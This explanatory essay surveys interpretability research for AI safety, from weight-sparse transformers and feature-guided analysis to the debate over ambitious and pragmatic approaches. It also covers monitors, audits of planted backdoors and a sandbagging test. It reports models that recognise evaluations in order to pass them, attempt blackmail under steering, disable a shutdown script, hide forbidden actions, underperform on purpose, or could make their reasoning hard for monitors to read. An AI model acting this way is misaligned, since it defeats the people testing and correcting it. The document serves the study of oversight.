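1. An early layer writes two numbers at the opening mark. The first is positive for either kind of mark. The second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention unit uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second number to the current position.
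3. A positive number raises the score of the double mark, and a negative number raises the score of the single one.

The complete diagram has 12 units and 9 connections. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of their connections play no part in this task. Some units have the same meaning throughout the training data, but others also respond to something else.

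A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The model detects opening brackets and averages the detector's value over all the tokens so far. If the average is above a threshold, the model treats the list as nested and closes it with two brackets. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After 10 tokens, one open bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the model answers correctly. After 40 tokens, two open brackets give only 0.05, so the model would probably close the list with one bracket by mistake.

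The researchers confirmed that the full model makes this mistake on long lists. They could also cause the opposite error by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. Ordinary models of similar ability were vulnerable to long lists too. These results support the description better than a high score on the original task would, because it predicted errors on inputs that weren't used to find it.

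However, the researchers chose the three circuits they interpreted by hand because they seemed simple, and each took about a day to interpret. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several units that also had other functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looked beyond selected circuits and found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights could be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

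Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, a much larger increase than a concept module requires. Making a model sparser at a fixed size makes it easier to read but less capable. Making it larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both readability and capability, but the researchers have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models to ever match the efficiency of ordinary ones, so nobody is likely to build a leading commercial model this way.

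They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model alongside small maps, called bridges, that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. During training, they also ran mixtures of the two models, switching from one to the other partway through, and trained the output to match the ordinary model's. In one test, the prompt contained an opening double quotation mark. The researchers changed the quotation type to "single" in the sparse model and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

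The bridged model is a replacement model, like those behind attribution graphs, and it could reach the right activations by different steps from the original model. The mixed runs make this less likely but don't rule it out. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models only on important subjects such as deception or refusal, which would take much less computation than explaining everything a large model does.

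### Tying internal features to written requirements

Engineers normally check software against written requirements. For example, a system that guides an aircraft along a taxiway might be required to estimate the aircraft's position to within a metre whenever the centre line is visible. An ordinary network has no variable called "centre line visible", so no program can check this requirement directly. Feature-guided analysis, a method from software engineering, looks for conditions on a trained network's neurons that can be used in place of the missing variable.

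The engineer labels a few hundred images by whether they show the feature, runs the network on them, and trains a decision tree on the activations. The tree produces rules such as "if neuron 12 is between 0.3 and 1.7 and neuron 40 is below 0.2, the centre line is visible". The engineer keeps only the rules that have no exceptions in the images used to train the tree, then tests them on other labelled images.

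Researchers tried this in 2023 on TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's distance and angle from the centre line. They labelled 450 images by hand and used the resulting rules to sort 2,000 images. The rules marked 1,822 as showing the centre line and 79 as not showing it, and the other 99 matched neither rule. The network often broke its accuracy requirement on images with shadows or dark skid marks, so the developers learned what kinds of image to add to the training data. The rule for a missing centre line could also serve as a monitor that rejects such images while the system is running.

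Engineers could also replace the words "centre line visible" in the requirement with the condition on the neurons. A verification program could then try to prove that every activation meeting the condition leads to an acceptable output. The 2023 study left such proofs for later work. A successful proof would cover the condition, not the centre line. On a second network, which detects objects for self-driving cars, rules that held for every image used to find them were right only 69% to 74% of the time on new images. A proof based on one of those rules would often apply to images without the feature and would not cover images that show the feature but don't meet the condition.

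## How faithful a description must be for each use

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will not deceive its users, though engineers can hope to prove that an aircraft's guidance system meets a written requirement. Researchers disagree about whether to work towards such a proof for language models. Those who pursue ambitious interpretability try to fully reverse engineer a network into a readable account of everything it computes. Those who pursue pragmatic interpretability accept partial descriptions and judge them by their results on tasks that matter for safety.

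### The case for full reverse engineering

Suppose a model behaves badly only when a particular phrase appears, which happens in one conversation in 10 million. A developer who tests a million ordinary conversations has less than a 10% chance of seeing the bad behaviour. A partial description of the model may omit the mechanism that responds to the phrase, so only a complete description could show that no such mechanism exists.

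*What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* suggests that ambitious interpretability might one day let developers be sure that an AI is reporting its beliefs honestly. The post identifies no benefit from pragmatic interpretability beyond making existing safety methods somewhat more effective.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by one of the researchers behind weight-sparse transformers, argues that knowing the mechanism also has an everyday use, because it can make it much easier to find out what is going on. The author thinks claims that the programme has failed are exaggerated, since researchers keep finding simpler and more faithful circuits.

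### The pragmatic case

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it was giving up the goal of complete reverse engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team was disappointed with the field's progress, including its own. Sparse autoencoders still made large reconstruction errors, and there was no sign that these would disappear. Networks often compensate when a researcher disables one part, which makes interventions hard to interpret. Models had also begun to work over many steps and use tools, so a complete account would have to cover much more than a single pass through the layers.

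The team now starts from a proxy task, a measurable problem on a current model that stands in for a problem expected on future ones. One such task is finding a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model. The team tries simple methods first, such as prompting, probes and reading the chain of thought, and develops new ones only if those fail. It wishes it had worked this way in 2024, when it spent months improving the reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders without knowing how high a score they needed to be useful.

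Google DeepMind's main example comes from Anthropic. In the company's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The team derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoder features did no better. Google DeepMind concludes that a very incomplete understanding of the model was enough.

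Steering Sonnet 4.5 along one direction stopped it from mentioning tests and led it to attempt blackmail. This was enough to make the 0% blackmail rate measured without steering look unreliable, but not to establish the true rate. Steering can cause misbehaviour as a side effect, and Google DeepMind calls ruling this out a core difficulty. Several other directions also stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't lead it to attempt blackmail, so the result depends on which direction the researcher chooses. To estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, a developer would need to understand what each direction changes.

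Proxy tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a test and still miss strategic deception. The blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the score. Google DeepMind replies that a task can test understanding, as the search for a hidden goal does. This answers much of the objection, but auditors can pass such a test without learning anything about the model's internals, as those who searched the pretraining data did in the contest with Claude Haiku 3.5.

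A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans likely to pay off within ten years. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but expects too many to do so anyway because they enjoy it. Some evidence from AI supports the commenter's view. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the discovery of induction heads, attention units that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next, led to better designs for a rival type of network. In that case, however, understanding improved a system's performance, which doesn't guarantee that any system is safe.

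### One layer among several

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) argues against relying on interpretability to detect deception. Nanda once shared the hope that a deceptive model would find it much harder to fake its internal computation than to say what people wanted to hear, but now considers this a double standard. Critics of behavioural tests point out their deep flaws but overlook equally serious ones in interpretability. Its tools miss features, nobody has an independent record of the model's thoughts to check a readout against, and a capable model might learn to make its computations hard to read. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, summarises the conclusion as a warning that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

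Nanda still recommends interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards, because even an inaccurate method helps if it fails on different cases from the others. Suppose a monitor that reads the chain of thought misses 20% of dangerous actions and a probe misses 60%. If their failures are independent, only 12% of dangerous actions get past both. If the probe catches only actions that the first monitor also catches, 20% still get through.

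The argument weakens if the other safeguards get worse. If the chain-of-thought monitor also came to miss 60%, the two together would miss 36%, and the probe's miss rate would have to fall to 20% to bring the total back to 12%. One commenter on Nanda's post thought it reasonably likely that chain-of-thought monitoring would fail on the models that most need controlling, because they would reason in a form people can't read. GPT-6 Astra still reasons in words, but OpenAI's findings about it have made this concern more pressing.

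### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team was long the best-known advocate of breaking a model down into all its parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now focuses on monitoring misalignment that models do not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise, at several levels of abstraction.

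One reason for urgency is that reading a model's text may catch fewer problems as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is that investigators want to know what the model was thinking in a growing number of incidents, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey also wants to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment. None of these reasons implies that full reverse engineering is impossible. The first strengthens the case for more complete descriptions, because what a monitor misses matters more when fewer other methods can catch it.

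OpenAI may be interested in the more ambitious approach. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function, full reverse engineering is more feasible than Nanda's team assumed in 2025, although a complete description would still be extremely long.

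### When a description may leave out detail

A complete description is not necessarily useful. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) point out that a language model could in principle be written as a single enormous mathematical function, which would omit nothing but would not explain why the model behaved as it did in a particular case. They favour explanations that identify causes, and count X as a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stayed fixed. Neuroscientists look for such causes at many levels, from the chemistry of a synapse to memory and reasoning.

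A higher-level explanation can leave out lower-level detail if the detail makes no difference to the answer. An engineer can predict how much heating a sealed can of gas will raise the pressure without knowing where any molecule is, because every ordinary arrangement of molecules at a given temperature produces practically the same pressure. Total cholesterol doesn't meet this condition as a cause of heart disease, because the effect of a given total depends on how much of it is LDL and how much is HDL. Interchange interventions apply a similar test to neural networks by replacing some of a network's internal activations with those from another input and checking whether the output matches what the higher-level explanation predicts.

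Whether an omission is acceptable therefore depends on the question. The temperature of the gas doesn't help predict when a particular molecule will hit the lid. A short description that ignores nearly everything in the network may correctly explain why the model answered in Russian. But a description that ignores most of the network can't establish whether anything in the model could make it deceive a user, unless there is evidence that the ignored part is harmless. So the ambitious side is right about what a guarantee requires, even if Nanda is right that nobody knows how to provide one.

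### Raising a hypothesis

The least demanding use of a description is to suggest an explanation that investigators then check by other means. Most of the suggestions can be wrong, because investigators lose only the time it takes to reject a false one. A false suggestion does harm when it is plausible enough that investigators accept it without checking or stop looking for other causes.

To justify using a tool this way, researchers should show that it leads to confirmed causes that simpler methods would have missed. Simpler methods often work well. For example, Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down while it was working on math problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown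 took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to look at its activations.

Sparse autoencoders did better in a study of hallucination. Researchers found features that distinguished people and things the model knew facts about from those it did not. They had not been looking for these features, so they could not have trained a probe for them. Steering with the features provided a check that their labels could not. It could make the model invent an answer or say "I don't know" to an easy question.

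### Flagging a case for review

A flag sends a case to a person or to a more expensive monitor. As with b in the toy network, the description only has to correlate with the danger, even if it is wrong about the cause. A commenter on Nanda's post gives the example of a model that writes a cake recipe while its activations represent complex bioengineering. A reviewer would want to see that case whatever the explanation was.

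The tolerable number of false alarms depends on how many cases reviewers can handle. Missed cases are tolerable if other safeguards catch enough of them, but not if the misses are concentrated among the most dangerous cases. Developers therefore need to measure error rates on realistic traffic, against determined attackers and for the combination of safeguards they use, and to repeat these measurements for each new model.

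Reviewers should not treat a flag as proof. Neuroscientists call this mistake reverse inference, which means concluding from activity in a brain region that a person is in a certain mental state, although the same region is involved in many others. Méloux and colleagues include it among the problems that interpretability could learn from. The word "manipulation" in the lens readout of Opus 4.6 was ambiguous in the same way. Another commenter on Nanda's post doubts that evidence from a model's internals would convince other people that the model was deceptive. Reviewers therefore have a practical reason to look for behaviour that outsiders can check, for example by editing the transcript and running the model again.

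### Predicting the effect of a change

A developer who changes a prompt, a training set or a direction in the activations needs a description that identifies what causes the model's behavior. The description can be imprecise about the size of the effect, but it is much less useful if it is wrong about whether the change increases or decreases a behavior, or if it omits a large side effect. One such side effect occurred when steering models against hallucination changed how often they refused harmful requests.

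The best evidence is a confirmed prediction that was made before the experiment, in terms that don't depend on the interpretability method. For example, if refusal depends on a single direction, ablating that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests. Google DeepMind would be more impressed to hear that steering with a direction from evaluation prompts increases blackmail, a behaviour anyone can measure, than to hear that a feature affects the output and has a label mentioning evaluation awareness.

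A description's predictions also have to be better than those of a simpler method. testingthewaters suggests checking whether an explanation is more informative than the prompt alone. The oracles and autoencoders in *Would this change your answer?* failed by that standard, because they did not help an AI predictor that could already read the transcript. testingthewaters also proposes difficult test material, such as random words, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and newly invented patterns. Méloux and colleagues argue more generally that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state its uncertainty, and test it against explicit alternatives. For a steering experiment, an obvious alternative is that any equally large disturbance would have had the same effect.

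Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, an organisation that studies AI oversight, wants to train a model to make such predictions. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, proposes turning each question about a model into a short program. To test for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, the program would work as follows:

1. Generate 20 tasks of a given kind, such as moderately difficult coding problems.
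2. Run the model on each task twice, once with a label announcing a safety evaluation and once without.
3. Have another model rate the skill of every reply from 0 to 10.
4. Report sandbagging if the average without the label is more than 1.5 points higher than the average with it.

If the averages were 7.2 without the label and 5.1 with it, the program would report sandbagging based on the gap of 2.1. Other programs could steer the model or fine-tune it. The oversight model would learn from a very large number of programs and their results, then predict results it had not seen, including which kinds of task were likely to produce a gap. People could check a prediction by running the program.

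This makes the evidence unusually easy to verify, because the prediction can be checked even if the oversight model doesn't understand the mechanism. But the evidence still depends on translating the question into code well. In the example, a model that ignored the label but recognised tests from their style would underperform equally in both runs, and the program would report no sandbagging. Steinhardt has published a staged plan for testing the approach, but its accuracy on the harder questions is not yet known.

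### Certifying that a danger is absent

When a developer uses a description to certify that a danger is absent, a single missed mechanism can make the certificate false. False alarms are tolerable because they only delay approval. The developer needs evidence about whatever the description omits, and Nanda asks whether one would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model.

However high the percentage of a network that a description explains, we also need to know something about the rest. If a description leaves 0.1% of a model with 8 billion weights unexplained, that is 8 million weights. The circuit that closes quotation marks in a weight-sparse transformer has nine connections, and a comparable circuit in an ordinary model might have about 150, so the unexplained weights could contain tens of thousands of circuits of that size. A plan to deceive people would presumably need a larger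 circuit, but the part that recognises a trigger could be small.

A commenter on Nanda's post proposes a way to avoid searching for hidden mechanisms. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run their description in place of the model and leave out the rest, along with anything harmful in it. They would then test whether the description works by itself. One reply says that existing explanations account for more like 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts they address. Another points out that a reconstruction can carry unwanted information in the exact strengths of its features, and that many individually understandable pieces may combine into something nobody expected. Replacing the model with a description can also reduce performance, as sparse autoencoder reconstructions did in 2024.

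Another commenter argues that developers need to know only whether deception is high and rising or low and falling from one model to the next. This is a lower standard, but it still requires a monitor whose miss rate stays about the same. Suppose one model deceives in 2% of cases and a monitor catches half of them, while its successor deceives in 6% and the monitor catches a tenth. Measured deception would fall from 1% to 0.6% even though actual deception had tripled. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning produced a similar divergence.

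Developers could support a narrower certificate with audits of models deliberately trained to misbehave. Even if auditors found the planted danger in all 20 models they tested, the true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Planted dangers may also be easier to find than ones that arise naturally. A limit on what the omitted parts can do in any combination would be stronger evidence. Adversarial parameter decomposition takes a step toward this by searching for the most damaging combination, but failing to find a damaging one doesn't prove that none exists.
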